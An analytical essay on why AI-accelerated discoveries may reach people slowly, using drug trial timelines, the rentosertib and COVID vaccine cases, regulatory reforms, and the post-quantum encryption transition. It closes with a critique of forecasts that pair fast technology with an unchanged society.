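Institutions could also start with the most valuable discoveries. If 20 of the 100 provide most of the benefit, institutions could have those 20 in use by year 50, even at one a year. People would then get most of the gain from fast discovery despite the queue, but only if someone can identify the best discoveries before testing them. AI might help with that, although one purpose of testing is to find out which discoveries are valuable.

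These calculations treat the discoveries as independent. If researchers need the results of one treatment in patients before they can design the next, testing delays also slow the research. Suppose a cure takes four attempts, each building on a test of the one before. With one-year tests, testing takes four years, which fits within Amodei's decade. He assumes something close to this, with delays of about a year for a very effective drug and "a few tries". With the six-year tests of the earlier example, testing takes 24 years, and slow institutions delay the discovery of the cure as well as its use.

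## From discovery to use: medicines and encryption

New medicines and new kinds of encryption both go through slow institutions before people can rely on them. Each medicine has to complete its own tests in patients, which mainly adds a fixed delay. Encryption also has a fixed delay, while experts try to break each new design. Capacity then limits how fast organisations can adopt it, because they have to find and replace the old code in a vast number of systems.

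### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve the molecule and test it in animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in patients, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

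In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly used figures from large drug companies to estimate how long each stage of drug development takes and how many projects pass it.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% | Laboratory work |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Biology, required tests |
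| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% | Cautious increases in dose |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% | Recruitment, time for the drug to act |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% | Recruitment, time for the disease to progress |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 years | 91% | Regulation |

The whole process takes 13.5 years. About 4% of projects end in an approved drug, or 12% of those that reach Phase 1. BIO, an American industry group, later found that from 2011 to 2020 drugs took 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, compared with 8 in the table, and that only 7.9% of those that entered Phase 1 were approved.

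Part of this time is biological, since doctors can't tell whether a drug slows a disease until the disease has had time to get worse. Part is statistical, because a trial needs enough patients to distinguish the drug's effect from chance. Regulators add time through their reviews and the tests they require. Companies also pause between phases to raise money or decide which drugs to pursue.

Two-thirds of drugs fail in Phase 2, often because they do not work well enough. AI could therefore help by choosing better targets as well as by working faster. If it raised the Phase 2 success rate from 34% to 68%, twice as many drugs would reach approval from the same number of Phase 1 trials. There is little sign of such an improvement yet. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, but only about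 40% passed Phase 2. The Phase 2 figure came from about ten drugs, too few to show an improvement on the usual rate.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company says this took about 18 months, which puts the start in mid-2019.

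| Date | Step | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Search for a target begins | 0 |
| February 2021 | Insilico chooses the molecule | 1.5 |
| February 2022 | Phase 1 begins | 2.5 |
| Mid-2023 | Phase 2 begins | 4 |
| November 2024 | Insilico announces Phase 2 results | 5 |
| September 2026 | First Phase 3 patient receives a dose | 7 |
| Late 2029 to late 2030 | Approval, if all goes well | 10 to 11 |

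The last two rows come from Insilico Medicine (2026), whose lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years.

With AI, the first stage took 1.5 years instead of the typical 4.5. Without those three years saved, rentosertib would take 13 to 14 years instead of 10 to 11, so AI made the whole project about 1.3 times as fast. The saving could be larger, because Paul and colleagues' 4.5-year figure excludes the time a company spends choosing its target, or smaller, because some chemists would have beaten the average without AI.

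Much of the remaining time was not spent waiting for biological effects. Patients in the Phase 2 trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, but more than three years passed between the start of that trial and the first dose in Phase 3. The last 22 months of that time came after the Phase 2 results were announced. Some of this period went on analysing and publishing the results and preparing the next trial, but halving it would have saved 11 months, nearly a third of the time AI saved.

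The drug still needs a Phase 3 trial. The Phase 2 trial had only 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 among the 17 on placebo, but the margins of error were wide enough to overlap. The new trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026).

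### How COVID vaccines took eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December. Both the laboratory work and the trials were fast, but the speed of the trials is harder to explain by better technology.

Companies overlapped steps they normally take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in one trial protocol, so they could move to the next phase without designing and setting up a new trial. Manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

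Governments carried much of the financial risk. The United States gave Moderna almost $1 billion for development and agreed to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion more. It also promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Some of these investments failed. Merck, for example, abandoned both of its COVID vaccines in January 2021.

The COVID vaccine trials could finish quickly because the disease was so common. Pfizer's had about 43,000 participants and reached its main result after 170 had caught COVID, 162 of whom had received the placebo. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long, or ten times as many people. A trial of a drug for lung scarring can't be sped up this way, because each patient's lungs have to decline before doctors can see whether the drug helps.

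The vaccines also drew on earlier discoveries. Scientists already knew from related coronaviruses that the spike protein was a good target and how to hold it in the right shape, and they had worked on messenger RNA for decades. The eleven months from a known virus to a vaccine do not include this earlier work.

The COVID response showed that institutions can remove commercial and administrative delays very quickly when governments pay and regulators put other work aside, but not that they could do so for hundreds of drugs at once. Officials can prioritize one disease by making others wait, but this does not help if AI produces ten times as many promising drugs for every disease.

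### Smaller trials and a jammed system

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from 2026, gives a reason to expect some improvement without reform. AI could produce drugs with larger benefits, and these need fewer patients. For a simple trial comparing averages in two equal groups, a common approximation is:

patients per group = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *d* is the average benefit of the drug and *s* is the standard deviation of patients' results, a measure of how much they vary. With this many patients, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual standard of evidence. Each group needs 400 patients if the benefit is a fifth of *s*, but only 100 if the benefit is twice as large.

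If each of rentosertib's 47 trial centres recruits one patient every two months, recruiting 320 patients will take about 14 months, and treating the last one will take another 12. A drug with twice the benefit would need 80 patients, whom the centres could recruit in three to four months, so the trial would take about 15 months instead of 26. The trial could not take less than a year, however large the benefit, unless regulators accepted a shorter test.

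Smaller trials also reveal less about safety. If 40 patients take a drug that seriously harms one person in 100, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them will be harmed. A regulator might accept this risk for a drug that treats a fatal disease but not for a headache pill. Closer monitoring after approval could catch some of these side effects, but only after more people had taken the drug.

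Amodei's larger worry is regulators' capacity to review drugs. He says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that many candidates will be ineffective or unsafe. He warns that if AI greatly increases the number of candidates, it "will simply jam or overload this system" unless regulators change.

He seems to be right about the number of applications but less clearly right about patients. If companies tested ten times as many drugs and each trial needed a quarter as many patients, they would need 2.5 times as many patients in total. Regulators would still have ten times as many applications to review, provided success rates stayed the same. Higher success rates would mean fewer failed trials but even more applications.

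He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests and dose-finding studies. He also suggests synthetic control arms, which replace some or all of a trial's placebo group with data on other patients. Without a placebo group, rentosertib's trial might need 160 patients instead of 320, which would save seven months of recruitment.

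Another proposal is to develop more surrogate endpoints, measurements that doctors can take early in place of the outcome patients care about. These could shorten the biological delay, which smaller trials cannot do. A treatment for ageing, for instance, might otherwise need decades of follow-up. But surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, made patients more likely to die. AI might find better surrogates, but researchers would still have to compare each one with real outcomes before regulators could trust it, which takes time.

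### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted some changes of the kind Amodei wants. In April 2025, it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some other medicines, with computer models and lab-grown human tissue among the replacements. In June 2025, it introduced vouchers for selected companies, promising them a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026, its leaders said the default requirement for approval would become one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two main trials.

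The FDA also proposed an easier route for treatments made for very few people. It modeled the proposal on the case of a baby in Philadelphia with a rare liver disease. In February 2025, when he was about six months old, doctors gave him a gene-editing treatment designed for his mutation. No one could run a Phase 3 trial of a drug for one patient, so under the new route the FDA would rely more on evidence that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease.

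Other countries have focused on starting trials faster. In September 2025, China's regulator cut its review of trial applications for certain innovative drugs from 60 working days to 30. British rules that took effect in April 2026 combine the regulator's review of a trial with the ethics review.

These reforms shorten parts of the process by weeks or months. A voucher could save about nine months, which is just under 6% of Paul and colleagues' 13.5 years. China's faster review saves about six weeks. Requiring one main trial instead of two saves a lot of money and requires far fewer patients, but it saves less time because companies often run the two trials in parallel. The change could do more to increase capacity, since the same hospitals could test more drugs.

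The vouchers, by contrast, do little to increase the FDA's capacity to review drugs, because they only give a few drugs priority. In 2025 the US government announced that it would cut 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said drug reviewers would keep theirs. The agency has since given its staff AI tools to help read applications, which could raise the number each reviewer can handle. Its main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024, and nothing the agency has announced would obviously let it handle 500 a year.

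### The 17 years from research to practice

Patients do not always get a treatment once it is approved. Researchers often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice, a figure that comes largely from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). They also estimated that only 14% of original research reaches practice at all.

Balas and Boren combined several estimates to get the 17-year figure. They looked at nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammograms and eye examinations for people with diabetes. Use of these procedures had risen by an average of about 3.2 percentage points a year since the main study supporting each one. At that rate, a procedure takes 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who should receive it. Getting a study published and indexed adds a little over a year.

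The estimate assumes that use rises in a straight line, although adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. Most of the nine procedures were routine checks or preventive measures, which doctors can easily forget and patients can put off. A new cancer drug, with a company promoting it and patients asking for it, may spread much faster. The estimate also depends on the choice of 50% as the end point. At the same rate, a target of 25% would have given about nine years instead of 17.

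Other studies have also arrived at 17 years, but *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found that studies measured lags between different points, some starting from research funding and others from publication. Their agreement is therefore partly a coincidence, and an average hides large differences between treatments. Adding the 17 years to the 13.5 years of drug development would also count some time twice, because a drug's main trials take place before approval and fall within both periods.

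The lag between discovery and use can almost disappear. On 16 June 2020, the British RECOVERY trial reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The National Health Service made it a standard treatment the same day. Hospitals already had the drug and the patients, and doctors knew how to use it. Few new treatments have all these advantages, but the example suggests that much of the usual lag is not fixed.

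### Replacing today's encryption

Websites, banks and governments rely on public-key cryptography. It lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network (key establishment), and lets people sign messages and software to prove where they came from. Chen explains in *Securing the Future* that the most common systems depend on mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could.

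No one is known to have built such a computer. But spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have one, so information that must stay secret for decades already needs better protection.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to submit replacements in 2016. According to Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post quantum encryption standards*, it picked four designs in 2022. It published the first three standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

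The delay was useful because cryptographers spent much of those eight years trying to break the candidates. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a design still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core. Cryptographers had studied it for more than a decade without breaking it, so a faster process might well have approved it.

Organisations then have to install the new standards. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026) set deadlines for the US government.

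| Milestone | Date | Years since the 2016 call |
|---|---|---|
| NIST picks four designs | 2022 | 6 |
| NIST publishes the first standards | 2024 | 8 |
| Deadline for key establishment in the most important federal systems | End of 2030 | 14 |
| Deadline for digital signatures in those systems | End of 2031 | 15 |
| Previous federal deadline | 2035 | 19 |

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. But the order's deadlines cover only "high value assets" and "high impact systems", not ordinary federal systems or the national security systems that have their own rules. The order also calls for a regulation that would require certain government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

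Other governments have set similar goals. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, while Google, Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare aim to finish by 2029.

The change has been much faster where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used quantum-resistant key establishment, little more than a year after NIST published the standard. Browser makers had sent the new code to users in ordinary updates. A power company with old control equipment has to find each device, ask the maker whether it can be updated, and perhaps buy a new one.

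### The AI-made results of late 2026

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results about lattices that one of its AI models had found, and it published them on 30 November. The results included a new quantum attack on some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than for an exponential attack. As a simplified example, suppose one attack takes 2^*n* steps and another takes *n*^(log₂ *n*). When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the first attack goes from 2^256 steps to 2^512, while the second goes only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the problem larger therefore gives much less protection against a quasi-polynomial attack.

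The real attack needs far more computation than this example suggests. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group says the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks would need fewer operations and are already impractical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the slower growth does not directly weaken them. The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will threaten the standards.

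The group recommended continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, consider combining different methods and make each method easy to replace. It urged NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics.

On 2 December, three US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the systems. The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice paper, but would not say whether it involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption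 threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Officials responded within days. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its new standards but that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition. It also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given rapid advances in AI.

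### Whether urgency shortened the timetable

The order of June 2026 cut the time remaining for key establishment in the most important federal systems from nine and a half years to four and a half. It gives quantum computers as the reason and does not mention AI. Measured from the 2016 call for designs, the official timetable shrank by only about a quarter, from 19 years to 14, because choosing standards had already taken the first eight years.

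The AI results of November and December have so far changed the tone of official advice but not the deadlines. The NSA's advisory came 30 days before an existing rule would require new national security purchases to use quantum-resistant encryption. After the American warning, Britain's NCSC called for "urgent action", but in line with its existing timelines. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports that the agency still wants organisations to focus on 2031 for high-priority systems. These responses came within a week, so governments may yet bring the dates forward.

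The earlier deadline may also be missed. NIST wrote in October that the federal deadlines "leave little margin", according to Coker. Under the order, NIST is to speed up its checks of encryption products, which could otherwise slow the switch, and to test the switch on some of its own systems by the end of 2027. That would leave three years to apply the lessons elsewhere.

Replacement standards are also slow to develop. If someone broke lattice cryptography, organisations would need designs that do not use lattices. For key establishment, NIST has selected one called HQC, and SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* gives 2027 as the expected date for the final standard. For signatures, NIST already has one, SLH-DSA. It is reviewing nine more signature designs and expects the review to take about two years, according to ExecutiveGov.

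AI could shorten such reviews, because searching for attacks is mathematical work whose results computers can often check. Anthropic's model found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group regards that failure as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The group has asked AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. Weeks of AI search might then replace some of the years that human experts spend looking for flaws, though a failed search cannot prove that no flaw exists.

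AI can help less with old equipment and tight budgets. Governments promised billions of dollars for COVID vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, but the executive order on encryption provides no new money. It directs agencies to look for savings, and its implementation is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

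## Whether fast technology with a slow society is inconsistent

In both medicine and encryption, researchers can find things faster than institutions can put them to use. A critic of compressed progress can turn this into a stronger charge, that a future of fast technology and slow society contradicts itself. The argument uses four statements:

- Within about ten years of powerful AI, people will be using its main benefits, not just hearing about discoveries.
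- Those benefits reach people through hospitals, regulators, firms and governments.
- These institutions will keep roughly their present pace.
- At that pace, new technology takes decades to come into wide use.

If the benefits have to pass through institutions that take decades, people cannot be using them within ten years, so the four statements cannot all be true. Any three can be true together. A forecaster can therefore avoid the inconsistency by rejecting one, but should have a good reason for rejecting it.

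### Published versions of the charge

No critic seems to have made the argument in exactly this form, so this is a reconstruction. The closest published version is *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal-welfare campaigners. Some of them expect AI to solve the technical problems of cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, but think regulation will keep holding it back. In a reply to readers, the essay's author rejects the idea that AI will greatly speed up technology "but nothing else about society will change", because an AI able to solve the technical problems would also be better than people at campaigning and policy. The author considers only two futures plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange.

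This claim goes well beyond what the four statements support. One campaigner had written that there was "no obvious mechanism" by which AI would reverse the politics behind bans on cultivated meat. The author replied that there was no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would survive. The campaigner has the better case for the first few years, because a ban stays in force until someone repeals it. The author also predicts nearly 100% unemployment even if AI gets no smarter than a very able human. That would certainly upset politics, but only after employers had replaced almost all their staff, so the prediction depends on fast adoption and is not a reason to expect it.

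Jan Kulveit makes a related charge against economists in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). He thinks many of them assume that property rights, firms and people's preferences will work much as they do now, and that some of their assumptions may contradict each other. For example, some economists expect comparative advantage to protect human jobs because AI, even if it is better at everything, will be reserved for its most valuable work. But the same economists treat AI as equipment that firms can copy. If a firm can start another copy to do an hour of someone's work for one cent, it has little reason to pay that person more than a cent for the hour.

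Amodei largely avoids this objection. He argues that comparative advantage will protect people's jobs in the short term, but not once AI is cheap and capable enough.

Kulveit also warns against relying on many assumptions at once. If a forecast needs ten independent assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is about 0.6%. Institutions are not independent, since firms probably still exist if courts still enforce contracts. But "society stays the same" combines many separate forecasts, and people may not notice they are making them. According to *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, people usually imagine advanced AI in a world basically like the present.

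Diplomatic Courier's *AI futurist runs amok* criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil on similar grounds, arguing that if change comes as fast as he expects, society and politics will have no time to adjust. This is a reason to fear such rapid change, but it doesn't show that the change won't happen.

### Contradiction, implausibility and missing explanation

A forecast can go wrong in at least three ways. A forecast that most patients will have a drug and that only trial volunteers will have it contradicts itself. A forecast that a poor country will build a full hospital system in a month is logically possible but causally implausible, because it conflicts with what we know about how things happen. A forecast of a possible result lacks an explanation if the forecaster has not said how the result would come about.

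Someone who accepts all four statements contradicts themselves only if the statements are worded strictly. "New technology takes decades" is true as an average, but individual lags vary widely. Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags varied by almost as much as their average length, and British hospitals adopted dexamethasone for COVID on the day of the trial result. To prove a contradiction, the critic would have to show that all the main benefits of AI would take more than ten years to spread, which the historical evidence cannot show.

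Against most actual forecasts, then, the critic can hope to show only that they are implausible or incomplete. Those are still serious faults.

### Does Amodei promise use, or only discovery?

Amodei clearly predicts adoption as well as advances in research. He forecasts that cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and he thinks 5 to 10 years is a reasonable time for perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach even the poorest countries. He suggests a goal of making the developing world substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today.

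The forecast for poor countries requires very fast diffusion. If discoveries arrive steadily for ten years and are equally valuable, half the benefit can reach the poorest countries by year ten only if everything discovered in the first five years gets there within five years. Amodei allows about one year for the trials of a very effective drug, which leaves four for making it, paying for it and distributing it. On Comin and Mestieri's trend, a technology invented in 1970 took about 16 years just to arrive in non-Western countries. With a lag that long, none of the decade's discoveries would reach the poorest countries by year ten.

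The forecast is easier to fulfill if a few early discoveries bring most of the benefit. Amodei mentions malaria vaccines that people would need only once, and ways to stop mosquitoes from carrying disease. One way is to release mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that blocks the disease, which they then pass to other mosquitoes. Another is a gene drive, which spreads a gene through a wild population and could wipe the mosquitoes out. Either would take one or a few central actions, while an ordinary campaign has to treat millions of people.

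These examples show that some benefits can reach people without going through hospitals. They still depend on governments, perhaps more than usual, because a country cannot easily refuse mosquitoes that its neighbour has released, so several governments might have to agree first. Few of the other benefits could spread this way, because doctors have to treat cancer or depression one patient at a time.

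Amodei's 2024 essay uses the near-eradication of polio to show what central campaigns can do. In his interview with Patel, he treats polio as the hardest case of slow diffusion, because people have had a vaccine for half a century and are still trying to reach the last remote places. Both points are fair, since a campaign can deliver most of a benefit long before it reaches everyone. Half the benefits in ten years is therefore a more realistic target than all of them.

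### Does he expect institutions to keep their present pace?

Amodei doubts that institutions will improve, but he does not predict that society will stay the same. He is less confident about economics and government than about medicine, because they depend more on human decisions. He sees no strong reason to think AI will naturally favour democracy or peace, and he admits that his ideas for better courts and public services may be "unrealistically utopian". Yet in the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the current economic system "will no longer make sense".

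Amodei's later writing is more worried about slow institutions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether society has the maturity to handle AI's power. In his policy essay later that year, he compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. He says AI can go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act.

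He thinks that legislatures are slow, that research will be fast, and that regulators will hold back the results unless they speed up. These claims are consistent. The 2024 essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, so its forecasts depend on institutions working well.

That makes them hard to refute, but the essay contains few details on how slow legislatures would reform regulators within ten years. He partly addresses this in his 2026 proposals by saying what regulators should change, but he doesn't explain why they would do it in time.

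### Does adoption have to take decades?

Amodei rejects this for medicines. He accepts that developing drugs is slow, but says that "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used". He contrasts health and consumer technology, which people usually adopt when they can decide for themselves, with technologies such as nuclear power, which depend on collective political decisions.

The history of how medicines spread only partly supports him. Cures may spread much faster than the routine care behind Balas and Boren's 17-year estimate, but a patient's choice to take a drug often depends on collective decisions about whether an insurer or government will pay for it.

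Amodei went further in the interview with Patel, saying that in rich countries it is hard for regulation to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. His example was the sale of American AI chips to China. He thinks the case for banning it is very clear, yet the sales continue because so much money is at stake. This is one case, and his 2024 essay points the other way, listing even elevators among the technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear.

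He is more pessimistic about places where markets work badly. He told Patel that the cures will not reach developing countries on their own, and he worries that someone in rural Mississippi might miss out too. His company works with philanthropists and health organisations for this reason. The claim that medicines spread easily is therefore weakest in the poorest countries, where his argument depends on it most.

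### The growth forecast

Forecasts of rapid economic growth are harder to reconcile with a slow society than forecasts of cures, because growth depends on most of the economy. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett note that Amodei never clearly argues in his 2024 essay for rapid growth through wide use of AI. The only large growth figure he gives is 20% a year, and it applies only to developing countries. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He calls this "a dream scenario, not what happens by default".

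Even his dream scenario of 20% growth a year would fall short of what he says it would achieve. Sub-Saharan Africa's output per person is about $2,000. It would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would need the full ten years to come near China's present level. He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would pass America's current level of about $75,000, but only countries that start above $12,000 could do that in ten years.

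By early 2026 he was making a larger claim, telling Patel that "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy". He attributed the figure to the 2024 essay, but no longer restricted it to developing countries or called it a dream. At those rates, the economy would be 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after ten years.

Growth that fast would probably require changes in ordinary businesses as well as in laboratories. Erdil and Barnett expect automation of ordinary jobs to matter more than faster research. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary of their argument, research and development has accounted for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many economic models produce growth of 20% a year or more, but under the assumption that machines can do every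 task. A forecaster who predicts 10 to 20% growth as well as a list of cures must therefore explain much more social change than one who predicts only the cures.

### Three imagined futures

If AI found cures for most cancers within ten years but nearly all of those cures were still in trials, there would be no inconsistency, because research and trials run at different speeds. Either a fixed delay in trials or a limit on how many can run at once would produce this gap.

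A combination of fast drug discovery and slow approval might not last, since patients would demand access. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists campaigned for drugs that were still in trials, and the FDA created faster routes to them. But nobody knows which candidates are cures until the trials end. People would see a long list of promising drugs, most of which might fail, so regulators could more easily resist the pressure.

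It is also consistent for the cures to be in wide use after ten years while legislatures pass laws no faster than today, because most steps between a discovery and a patient need no new law. Britain made dexamethasone a standard COVID treatment without reforming Parliament, and the FDA made its recent changes largely under powers it already had.

But only the legislatures can be slow in this future. Regulators, manufacturers and hospitals have to move much faster than they do now. Even slow legislatures could be a problem if they have to fund treatment. Curing two million people at $50,000 each would cost $100 billion, and a slow budget debate would delay their treatment.

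A future in which lifespans double but pensions, careers and families stay the same is much harder to defend. Suppose the same number of people are born each year, and everyone starts work at 20, retires at 65 and then receives a pension worth half the average wage, paid for by the people working at the time.

| Situation | Workers per pensioner | Share of wages needed for pensions |
|---|---|---|
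| Everyone dies at 80 | 3.0 | 17% |
| Ten years after deaths stop | 1.8 | 28% |
| Everyone dies at 150 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Everyone dies at 150 and retires at about 117 | 3.0 | 17% |

If lifespans double and the retirement age stays at 65, workers eventually have to contribute almost everything they earn to fund pensions. No policy can keep the retirement age, pension size and contribution rate all the same.

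Families would have to change as well. If people have children at 30, three generations are usually alive at once when everyone lives to 80, and five when everyone lives to 150. Someone who now inherits at 50 from a parent would have to wait until 120.

Unchanged pensions and doubled lifespans can coexist for about a decade, but not permanently. Amodei notes that lifespans might have doubled within his 5 to 10 years without anyone being able to tell yet. Even if deaths stopped completely, the oldest people in the example would be only 90 after ten years, and pensions would cost 28% of wages, which is expensive but possible.

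Rapid growth could keep the pension system solvent for longer. If wages rose sixfold and pensions rose only with prices, a pension would fall from half the average wage to a twelfth. Workers could then support everyone to the age of 150 for about 16% of their pay. But pensioners would fall far behind everyone else. It would also be hard to call a society slow if its wages had risen sixfold.

Amodei's own remarks on pensions have a similar problem. He says the finances of Social Security and Medicare, America's public pension and health programmes for older people, are likely to improve radically because the ratio of working-age to retired people will change drastically. But if people still retire at 65, longer lives make that ratio worse. It improves only if healthy 80-year-olds keep working, which requires different careers and probably a new retirement age. He also expects higher productivity,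 and cheaper health care would help Medicare, but the improvement he describes still depends on a social change he does not mention. His account is therefore incomplete, and it would be contradictory if he also claimed that working lives would stay the same.

### Ways out, and what they cost

A defender of compressed progress can narrow the claim to say only that AI will speed up discovery. This avoids the objection about slow adoption, but it leaves out most of the benefits that make the forecast attractive, including less cancer and better health in poor countries. The defence is also harder to make in medicine, because researchers do not know they have found a cure until they have tested it in people.

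Another reply is that different parts of society can move at different speeds. This is surely true, and a country can even grow rapidly while most places in it change slowly. Amodei told Patel he was worried that growth might reach 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places connected to it, and stay close to its current pace elsewhere. Suppose a region that produces 5% of a country's output grows by 50% a year, while the rest grows by 2%. After ten years the whole economy is four times as large, having grown by an average of 15% a year, and the region produces 71% of the country's output.

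So high average growth does not prove that most people's lives have changed. But it is hard to believe that taxes, migration and politics would stay the same in such a country, and Amodei calls the prospect "a pretty messed up world". Anyone who argues that fast technology is consistent with a slow society also has to explain why medicine, one of the most heavily regulated fields, would be among the fields that change fast.

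Innovators could instead go around slow institutions, and Amodei suggests new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Some government would still have to permit the trials, and other countries' regulators may not accept the results. Amodei also assumes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, which limits the ways it could get around institutions.

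The most direct solution is to speed up the institutions, as Amodei proposes for drug regulators. He also wants allied countries to align their approval rules so that they can test and approve drugs faster. But faster review is riskier, since a hurried process might have approved the flawed SIKE encryption design. Reform also takes time, and if Congress takes four years to change drug approval, only six years of a ten-year forecast remain. This solution also drops the assumption that society stays slow.

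### If the benefits do arrive in ten years

The rapid spread of a technology can also be evidence that society has changed quickly. Suppose that, ten years after powerful AI arrives, most people can get treatments that prevent Alzheimer's and cure most cancers. If those treatments came through regulators, factories and hospitals, these institutions must have worked far faster than they do today. Amodei accepts much of this, writing that the world would change a great deal even if AI accelerated only biology.

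How far the change would spread is less clear. *The future will be weirder than that* quotes an analogy by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences it as five years. In the fourth year, which covers 1820 to 1920, railways arrive in January, the telegraph in March and electric light in August, and by December there is a world war. Slavery ends, and the person moves from a farm to a factory. New technology came with enormous social change in that century.

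But some of the change between 1820 and 1920 happened because people died and others with different ideas grew up. In a compressed century, most people would live through all of it. If people live to 80, only about an eighth of the population is replaced in ten years, and less if the new medicines work. Religion, family customs and voting habits might therefore change much more slowly than hospitals. Amodei imagines something like this when he writes that, after cures for most mental illness, the world might "not be visibly different on the outside". If the benefits arrive, the institutions that deliver them must have changed quickly, but the rest of society could take longer.

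### Why benefits may be slower than dangers

Slow institutions may hold back AI's benefits more than its dangers. Patel raised this with Amodei, citing a bill introduced in Tennessee in December 2025 that would make it a crime to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. He argued that diffusion lags leave plenty of time for laws like this to block the benefits, while the dangers Amodei describes are already close.

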